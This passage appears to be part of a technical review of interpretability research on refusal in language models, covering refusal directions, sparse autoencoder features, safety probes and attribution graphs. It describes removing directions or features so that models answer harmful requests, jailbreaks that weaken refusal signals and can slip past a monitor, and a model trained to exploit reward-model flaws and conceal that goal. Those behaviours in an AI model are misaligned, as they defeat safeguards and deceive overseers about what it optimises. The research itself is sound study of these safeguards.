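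Removing directions gave less consistent results. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped between 70% and 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a single-category direction usually stopped far fewer, and never more than about 14% in Gemma. But the paper also reports that removing the general safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 2–14% it lists for that direction on the mixed test set. The mixed direction's success is also partly due to averaging. If 11 directions of equal length have pairwise similarities of 0.5, their average has a similarity of 0.74 with each.

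A single direction also describes over-refusals poorly. Maskey and colleagues found that removing the direction for harmful requests cut correct refusals from 68% to 20% in Llama 3.1 8B but reduced over-refusals less. The over-refusal direction varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Steering designed for each task eliminated over-refusals and preserved more of the correct refusals.

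Maskey and colleagues found that the activations for harmless prompts the model refused lay among those for prompts it answered on the same task. Zhao and colleagues had found that activations at the end of such prompts were closer to those for harmful prompts the model refused. The choice of prompts may explain the disagreement, since differences between tasks dominated the activations Maskey and colleagues studied.

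### Refusals for lack of knowledge

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoids the problem of a shared harmless average by using groups of four matched prompts. In one group, a prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real person's private number, and each would have an answerable control. The final set contained 213 groups for which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three were standard chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the other three were versions with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

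The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best, between a quarter and halfway through the network. This is stronger evidence of something shared than the similarities among the 11 categories, because each direction subtracts its own controls. The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto their common direction. That figure adds no new evidence, since it follows from the cosine similarity c:

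projection = √((1 + c) / 2)

Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71. The part of each direction outside the common one had a length of 0.32 to 0.39.

The overlap was asymmetrical. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls also correctly classified 81–86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on the knowledge prompts correctly classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The paper suggests that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a separate assessment of whether the question has a supported answer. The knowledge classifier may also have learned to recognise made-up names, which would help with the knowledge prompts but not with requests about real people.

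To find what was specific to each type of refusal, the researchers followed the part of the knowledge direction that safety refusals did not share. Knowledge and safety refusals differed little along this part until the final layers, where they moved in opposite directions. The researchers also identified the words that directions in the last layer promote. The direction common to both types promoted "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the types separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific signal weakened it more than removing random heads did.

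The paper describes refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later settles on the grounds. The evidence for a shared component is fairly strong, but it is weaker for this order. The asymmetry between the classifiers was already present in early layers, so the two types differ well before the final layers. Activations also usually grow with depth, and the measure of divergence isn't adjusted for their size, which could make a late difference look more abrupt.

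### One control axis or many mechanisms

These results have two possible explanations. The model might use different computations to detect harm, ignorance or a missing detail, which all feed one axis that triggers refusal. Or it might have several refusal mechanisms that look alike because steering strongly along any of their directions produces an apology. Either could produce similar effects under steering, so we can't tell from those effects which is correct.

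The similarity between knowledge and safety refusals and the separation of harmfulness from refusal are both evidence for a common axis. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* found that directions for different kinds of harm do not converge on a single direction. These results are what one would expect if many assessments led to the same decision.

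The representationally independent directions and the uneven effect on over-refusals suggest that refusal has several mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides further evidence, reporting that after the safety direction was removed, models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. That figure deserves limited weight because the paper's removal results were inconsistent. Overall, the evidence seems to best fit a shared axis that accounts for much of safety refusal, with additional routes for other kinds of refusal.

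Someone who only wants to raise or lower refusals can use the direction without knowing what it stands for, but using it to explain refusal leaves more questions open. Several directions can control refusal, so a vector that steers it may not be the one the model normally uses. A direction found with harmful prompts may also do little to explain why a model declined an unclear question.

A weak refusal signal is ambiguous too, because the model may have failed to detect harm or may have detected it without refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so a monitor that tracked only the refusal direction could miss them. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly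 classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

The two failures also need different remedies. A model that doesn't recognise harm needs better detection, while one that recognises it but still answers needs a stronger link between detection and refusal. *HARC* (2026) tries to strengthen that link with a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response.

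## Splitting refusal into sparse features

A refusal direction can mix several properties, so researchers have tried to split it into parts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations, without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. If the split works, people can interpret and test each feature involved in a refusal separately.

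### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a language model, usually the residual stream after a particular layer. Its encoder turns an activation x, which has n numbers, into a longer vector f of feature strengths. Its decoder turns f back into an estimate of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and the b terms are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of feature directions weighted by their strengths. The vector f is a sparse code because almost all of its entries are zero for any one token. For example, the dictionary in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* has 32,768 features and uses 50 at a time.

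Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

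The penalty also shrinks the features that remain. Lowering a feature's strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The penalty in this design depends on the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values.

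The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation, so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A second measure is how much worse the language model's next-token predictions get when x̂ replaces x. The two measures can give different results. He et al. found that allowing more active features had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

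### Choosing, testing and labelling features

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most studies of refusal use public dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher chooses a dictionary size and a layer, often one where the refusal direction works well. Many public dictionaries come from base models, so the researcher should check how well the chosen dictionary reconstructs the chat model's activations.

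The next step is to rank the features. Some studies do this by how closely each feature's direction matches the refusal direction, others by how much its activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and others by attribution patching. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares how often each feature is active on harmful prompts the model refused and on harmless ones it answered. It excludes prompts the model handled wrongly and reads the activations just before the answer begins, so that the features reflect the decision more than the wording of the request.

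A feature's high rank doesn't show that it affects refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, one feature associated with apologies was active on 97% of refusals, yet amplifying it never made the model open with an apology. A different feature, which produces the refusal's opening word, had the causal effect.

Researchers therefore intervene on the features. Removing a set S of features, whose directions are dᵢ, gives

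x′ = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ (summed over the features in S)

This form keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the test does not mix the effect of the features with the effect of a poor reconstruction. *REINS* (2026) includes a control that sets the same number of randomly chosen features to zero.

Experiments that add features need controls too, as He et al. show. Adding one refusal feature to Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. Adding a random feature cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 2%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the 2% may reflect broken text more than compliance.

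The last step is labelling the features, which is automated because nobody can read tens of thousands of them by hand. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't, then proposes a concept that the activating texts share. A model then marks which new texts fit this label, and the label scores well if the marks match the feature's actual activity. Even a good label may not explain a feature's role in refusal. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) examined ten features that its method had selected for making answers safer, and only four responded most strongly to text that was clearly about safety.

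### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, combined two of these rankings in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they shortlisted the features closest to the refusal direction in every layer, then used attribution patching to choose the 20 that mattered most. Neither step was reliable alone: attribution patching measures effects only on the next token, and ranking by closeness to the refusal direction did not identify causal features in Gemma. Suppressing the combined selection made both models answer harmful requests. Yeo and colleagues selected the features on the same prompts they used for this test, so the result shows which features mattered for those prompts, not how well the selection generalises.

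To separate harm from refusal, they repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for every category. They called these refusal features and treated the rest as harm features specific to particular categories. Suppressing the refusal features produced more harmful answers than suppressing a category's own harm features, even on requests from that category.

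They then suppressed the harm features and measured the strength of the refusal features at the formatting tokens after the request. The first two numeric columns show the proportional fall in that strength. The last two show the fall in the probability that the answer starts with "I", as these models' refusals usually do.

| Model | Refusal features, harm features suppressed | Refusal features, random features suppressed | "I", harm features suppressed | "I", random features suppressed |
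|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The comparison was strict because the random sets were 100 times larger than the sets of harm features. Zhao and colleagues had found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and this result adds evidence that one drives the other.

The names of the two groups are less well supported, because a feature that represents harm in general would appear in all seven lists and so count as a refusal feature. The intervention also multiplied feature strengths by a negative number, although an SAE never produces negative strengths. Its effects may therefore be larger than the effects that harm features have on an ordinary prompt.

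Yeo and colleagues also compared explicit harmful requests with versions reworded to look innocent. The refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama when the reworded request succeeded as a jailbreak, but only 18% and 10% weaker when it failed. In successful jailbreaks, the harm features were 49% weaker in Gemma but only 10% weaker in Llama. Llama seems to have still represented the harm without refusing, much as Zhao and colleagues had found with directions, while in Gemma the rewording probably weakened both signals.

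### Features that switch on when others are removed

An overlapping team, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models for larger sets of features. The search has three stages:

1. It collects the features closest to the refusal direction in each layer, and widens the selection until removing it stops the refusal.
2. It discards features, a few at a time, if they barely affect the probability of "I" as the first word.
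3. It looks for further features that interact with the remaining ones.

The third stage uses a factorisation machine, which learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with the formula

ŷ = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its individual effect. The last term covers pairs of features, where the dot product of vᵢ and vⱼ sets the additional effect of both being active. Features with similar v vectors interact with other features in similar ways, so the search adds the features whose v vectors are most similar to those of the features from stage 2.

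Before any intervention, Gemma complied with 4 of 861 harmful requests and Llama with 71. With the stage 2 features removed, they complied with 33% and 70%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced 5 successes in Gemma and none in Llama, so the effect depended on which features were removed.

However, 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. When Prakash and colleagues stopped removing these inactive features, successes fell from about 600 prompts to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so these features must have become active once the others were removed, much as backup heads do in GPT-2.

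The connection between this redundancy and the harmful request is less clear. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features switched on at system tokens, nearly all of them at the special token that opens every text. The model reads from left to right, so its activation at that token can't depend on what the user asks later. In their other study, Yeo and colleagues excluded the opening token because its activations were abnormally large and uninformative. In Gemma, the features do have some connection with refusal. Amplifying them at the opening token made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful, and amplifying them more made it refuse to discuss the subject. The same test in Llama mostly produced broken text with a few instances of "no", so the evidence for backup refusal features is better in Gemma.

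The selected features were also hard to interpret. Of the 110 in Llama, 22 had labels about punctuation, only 7 had labels about harm, violence or safety, and 59 fitted no clear group. Three annotators used labels and example texts to judge which categories of harm a sample of features related to. Their majority answers matched the categories that actually activated the features only 13% of the time.

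Removing the features also made Llama worse at predicting general text. Its average loss on a large collection of such text rose from 2.46 to 3.35, which multiplies its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) by about 2.4. Removing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. Prakash and colleagues describe the feature method's loss as slightly higher, which understates the difference in this model.

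### Comparing sparse and dense interventions

Supporters of SAEs often argue that removing a few relevant features should disturb a model less than changing its activations along a dense direction. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, July 2026) tested this by comparing the two methods at equal sizes of change, measured relative to the size of the residual stream. An answer counted as a success only if a safety judge rated it unsafe and an automatic check found it coherent.

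Comparing the removal of SAE features at one layer with steering against the refusal direction at every layer is unfair when both methods make the same total change. In Gemma-2-9B, feature removal at first looked more efficient. But if the total change is 0.3, a method that acts on one layer can apply all of it there, while one that spreads it evenly over the model's 42 layers applies only about 0.007 to each. Steering may then look weak only because its effect is so diluted.

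Luo and colleagues therefore added two baselines that act only at the SAE's layer. One steers along the ordinary refusal direction. The other first restricts that direction to the space spanned by the selected SAE features, so it can move the activation in the same directions as the SAE method. The table shows the success rate of the SAE method minus that of each baseline, in percentage points, over 960 tests on harmful prompts.

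| Relative change | Dense, all layers | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer and same space |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

Only the −0.6 is small enough to be due to chance. The reversal also appeared with a second safety judge. At the largest change, the SAE method also lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 11 to 12 points more than the same-layer baselines did.

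One likely reason is that SAE features are only partly aligned with the refusal direction. If a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that direction, removing one unit of the feature moves the activation by 0.5 along the refusal direction and by 0.87 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular movement uses up the budget and may disturb other abilities. Luo and colleagues also chose their features only by closeness to the refusal direction, a method that Yeo and colleagues had found unreliable in a smaller Gemma model. A better selection method might narrow the gap.

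The SAE method kept a large advantage in two other models, but it is unclear whether the advantage is real. In Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate was 30 to 38 points higher than that of dense steering with the same total change. In Gemma-2-27B, it succeeded on 75% of prompts with a relative change of 0.28, while dense steering succeeded on 43% with a change of 0.60. But Luo and colleagues tested these models only against the all-layer baseline, the comparison that had misled them in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama baseline also looks suspiciously weak, since it never succeeded on more than 6% of prompts, while Maskey and colleagues had stopped most correct refusals in the same model by removing a refusal direction.

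The same study found two ways a safety judge can overcount harmful answers. With 3,200 features removed, only 31% of Gemma-2-9B's answers were coherent, but the judge still rated some of the incoherent ones unsafe. One person read 30 of these, and all were degenerate text with no meaningful harmful content. In Gemma-2-2B, the judge overcounted even when incoherent answers were excluded. With 1,600 features removed, it rated 48% of answers both unsafe and coherent, while a second judge, which checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request, counted 0.8%. For dense steering in the same model, the two judges gave similar rates of 42% and 36%. Yeo and Prakash and their colleagues also studied a 2B Gemma model, but they used the second kind of judge, so this error is unlikely to explain their results.

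No single feature controlled refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the feature most closely tied to refusal produced harmful answers to at most 4% of prompts, and the average for top-ranked features was below 0.2%. The link to refusal weakened quickly down the ranking, so selecting more features mostly added unrelated ones. Removing 1,600 random features reduced accuracy on the maths problems from 70% to 38% but barely changed a general knowledge score.

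The dense method was also better at strengthening refusal. Adding the refusal direction cut harmful compliance from 91% to 30% and lowered maths accuracy by 3 points, while amplifying SAE features to get the same reduction lowered it by 19. Luo and colleagues conclude that SAEs are more precise for removing a behaviour and that dense steering is better for adding one. The claim about removal doesn't fit their own fair comparison in Gemma-2-9B.

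### Detecting harmful intent

SAE features might still be useful for monitoring, which requires no change to the model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them for detecting harmful intent in prompts. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to generalise better, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

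They trained both kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used new datasets, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, so a probe could not succeed by memorising the ones from training.

The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on this test, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A probe with one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted it almost perfectly but did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

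Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.048 on prompts unlike those in training, but by only 0.002 on similar prompts. The lost information therefore mattered most when the probe had to generalise. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it.

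The features did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions across 113 classification tasks and found that simpler methods could also detect this kind of flaw. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

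These results seem to conflict with those of Yeo and colleagues, who reported that a probe on refusal features far outperformed an ordinary probe on successful jailbreaks (66% to 3% in Llama). But their test counted "harmless" as the correct answer for these jailbreaks, because the model had treated the requests as harmless. The ordinary probe's 3% score therefore means it classified 97% of the jailbreaks as harmful, which is what a safety monitor should do. Refusal features seem better at predicting the model's response, while an ordinary probe is better at detecting harmful intent.

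Peng and colleagues replied to the negative results by distinguishing two uses of SAEs. In the failed tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, and simpler methods can find a known concept from labelled examples. SAEs should be more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, as with the question marks. For refusal, researchers would use SAEs to suggest what a direction contains, then test those suggestions by other means.

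Later work has reported successes with known concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses public SAEs to defend models against jailbreaks. Its main feature-selection method requires the original harmful request to appear word for word inside the jailbreak, but the defence still outperformed alternatives on attacks that rewrote the request. The steering method in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* achieved the best overall safety score among the methods the paper compared. These results make it hard to dismiss SAEs for practical control, but they don't overturn the DeepMind result, which concerned detection.

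### Missing and divided features

A dictionary splits an activation into readable parts but leaves some of it unexplained. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the SAE explained only half of the variance, so the dictionary missed much of what happens during a refusal. Using more active features reduces the error but gives the researcher more features to interpret. In the post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues warn that better reconstruction may not help with the task.

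Larger dictionaries can also divide a concept in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, one broad feature becomes several narrow ones, such as separate features for requests about weapons, drugs and fraud. In feature absorption, a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some of the inputs where the broad one should activate. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for harm and another for bombs. If the bomb feature's direction already includes harm, the SAE can leave the harm feature at zero on requests about bombs, which reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppressing the harm feature would then leave the harm signal for bombs intact. He et al. suspect that both problems made their 65,000-feature dictionaries for attention outputs less stable than their 16,000-feature ones.

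SAEs may miss other concepts entirely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. Features specific to harmful requests are probably rare in general web text, so an SAE trained on it may well miss them.

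They also compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random, partly frozen components. The restricted versions scored about as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). A sensible label and a successful intervention are therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's own features. However, one type of restricted SAE could still rotate each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start. This left considerable room for learning, so the comparison is weaker evidence against ordinary SAEs than the scores suggest.

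Training data also matters, as the DeepMind team's partial improvement with chat data shows. Even two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts may share only about 30% of their features, according to a measurement cited by Prakash and colleagues. A list of refusal features is therefore more convincing if the same features appear in several SAEs.

Newer dictionaries fix some of these problems. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope cover more recent models, and He and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of chat versions of Qwen3, so researchers no longer have to use a dictionary trained on a base model. But those activations came from educational web pages. The DeepMind team first used similar SAEs, trained on a chat model reading ordinary web text, and found that real chat responses improved them. The team thought Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together,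 seemed a promising answer to absorption, but these SAEs were among the three designs that recovered few features in the artificial test.

### Features mixed with the language of the prompt

A feature that affects safety may also affect which language a model writes in. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, compared safety features with language features in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B across eight languages. They selected the five features that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best identified each language, then measured how similar the safety features' directions were to the language features' directions. In the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest, the average similarity was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma.

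The similarity predicted the side effects of removing harm features. Removing them while the models answered Hindi prompts reduced harmful answers in all three models. In Llama and Qwen, where the similarity for Hindi was above 0.5, much less of the output was in Hindi, and 76% and 79% of answers were fully fluent. In Gemma, where the similarity was 0.04, the output stayed in Hindi and 95% of answers were fluent.

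Another test replaced harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. The share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, whose features for the two languages were very similar, but by less than 1 point in Llama, where they were almost unrelated. Choosing safety features orthogonal to the language features kept the output in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12% instead of 20%.

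Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute the differences to the models. However, they trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen, while for Gemma they used Gemma Scope, which has a different design and training data. Some of the apparent separation in Gemma may therefore come from its SAEs, and a fair comparison would need SAEs of the same type for all three models.

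## Tracing how features lead to a refusal

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features but doesn't show how they affect one another. To test whether harm features drive refusal features, Yeo and colleagues had to suppress the former and measure the latter. An attribution graph estimates all such connections at once, for one prompt and one output token. It is a circuit with features as its nodes, the kind Arditi and colleagues proposed building after their search through heads and neurons.

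Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An overlapping team used it to study refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

An SAE rebuilds an activation at one place, so it says nothing about what an MLP block does with that activation. A transcoder instead learns to predict the block's output from its input, using a sparse set of features, and can therefore stand in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

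a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream entering the MLP block at layer l, a(l) lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the estimate of the block's output. JumpReLU, which some newer SAEs also use, sets values below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises both reconstruction error and the number and strength of active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

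Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new copy of the feature every time. On a prompt about capitals and countries, single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But the model may well perform those seven steps, in which case the shorter graph misdescribes how it works.

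The transcoder is also far from a perfect substitute. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate back in at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run.

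By construction, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

The differences added back appear in the graph as error nodes, each representing what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and token. Error nodes connect to later nodes but have no inputs from earlier ones, and researchers can't label them, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

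### Computing and pruning the graph

With attention held fixed and the MLP blocks replaced, each feature's input is a simple sum. The connection from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of the source and w(s→t) measures how far one unit of it moves the target's input, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a "harmful request" feature receives input from a feature for dangerous chemicals, with strength 4 and weight 0.5, and from a feature for user requests, with strength 2 and weight 0.5. An error node adds another 0.6. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6, so the graph can explain five-sixths of this feature's activity, and the remaining sixth has no known source.

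Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which nodes to keep, the method ignores the signs of the connections and scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, a harm feature might supply 25% of the input to the output token and 80% of the input to a refusal feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the output token. The harm feature's influence is then 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.65. Pruning removes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues could usually discard about nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of the explanation. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while one that pruned less left 236.

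The researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes, such as all the features that respond to the word "digital", and label each group. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so the simplified diagrams in the published studies depend on human judgement.

### Testing the graph on the real model

A graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test one, the researchers change a group of features in the original model, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. They choose the labels and groups before they see the results.

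Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The researchers usually apply a change over a range of layers and block its knock-on effects within that range. Results inside the range must then agree with the graph's direct connections, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is correct. Changes in the model's output are much better evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more broadly and found that graph influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the earlier feature had on the later one. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short paths deserve more trust than long ones.

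### A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) began with a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused because mixing the two creates a toxic gas, but it would write an advertisement for either product alone. This is a better test than a request that names a weapon, because no single word in the prompt is harmful and the model has to combine two harmless facts to recognise the danger.

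Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so the team built the graph backwards from that token. Like the refusal scores used in patching, this proxy captures only the start of the answer. To check the graph, they then removed key nodes from the original model and found that this could bypass the refusal.

The steps leading to refusal were clear when the model was asked directly for instructions to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons, which combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These in turn activated features for dangerous weapon requests. Together with features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant, the weapon-request features activated a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the model more likely to output "I".

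To find out whether this path was typical, the researchers looked at connections that don't depend on one prompt. The obvious measure is the fixed weight Vᵢⱼ between features i and j through the residual stream, but with millions of features, many pairs have large weights and never occur together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how often and how strongly both features are active:

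TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E means the average over a large body of text. If the weight between two features is 5 but they are never active together, their score is 0. If the weight is 0.5 but feature i has a strength of 4 whenever j is active, the score is 2. The measure works poorly for inhibition, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two will rarely be active together.

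Lindsey and colleagues used this measure to work backwards from a general harmful-request feature and found features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer security. These were active mostly in ordinary text, not in conversations. Working forwards, they found refusal features in later layers. They also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused and strongly connected to one another.

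Harmful-request features were often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the start of the answer. These positions are close to where patching had revealed a refusal signal in Llama 2 and where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse. The order of the steps in this much larger commercial system also agrees with Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal and with Yeo and colleagues' suppression tests.

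The recurring features fell loosely into several groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier, and they see it as consistent with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. But several groups of features could all contribute to one common axis.

They also suggest that the path might form when fine-tuning connects the many separate kinds of harm a model learned about in pretraining to general harmful-request features that trigger refusal. Their evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, because a dictionary trained on text with few refusals would contain few refusal features whatever the model had learned. The proposal does fit the finding that fine-tuning reuses existing parts of a model but changes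 their connections.

### A hidden goal with a second route

Another case from the same study shows why it helps to trace every path to an output, not only those through a feature of interest. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about these flaws from fictional research documents. They included preferences for recipes that contain chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this goal when asked.

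Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws described in the documents. It was active on all 100 short questions and statements they tried when each was formatted as a conversation, but on only one without that formatting. The goal seemed to have become part of the model's role as an assistant.

Graphs for two unwanted behaviours traced both to this feature and several related ones. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. When asked about law schools, the unmodified model ended 42% of its answers with advice to call the emergency services and 56% with advice to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

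In the third graph, the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in soup and answered "Chocolate", but the path through the named features was, by contrast, weak. Features for ordinary recipe content, such as herbs, supported the answer more strongly, through a direct connection they had acquired to the word "chocolate". Because the model had repeatedly added chocolate during training, doing so probably no longer depended on the goal.

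Suppressing the named features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that the hidden goal caused the answer and might not have looked for the habit. They could make the same mistake with refusal, because suppressing a harm feature can stop a refusal even when that feature contributed only a little to it.

### A refusal for an unexpected reason

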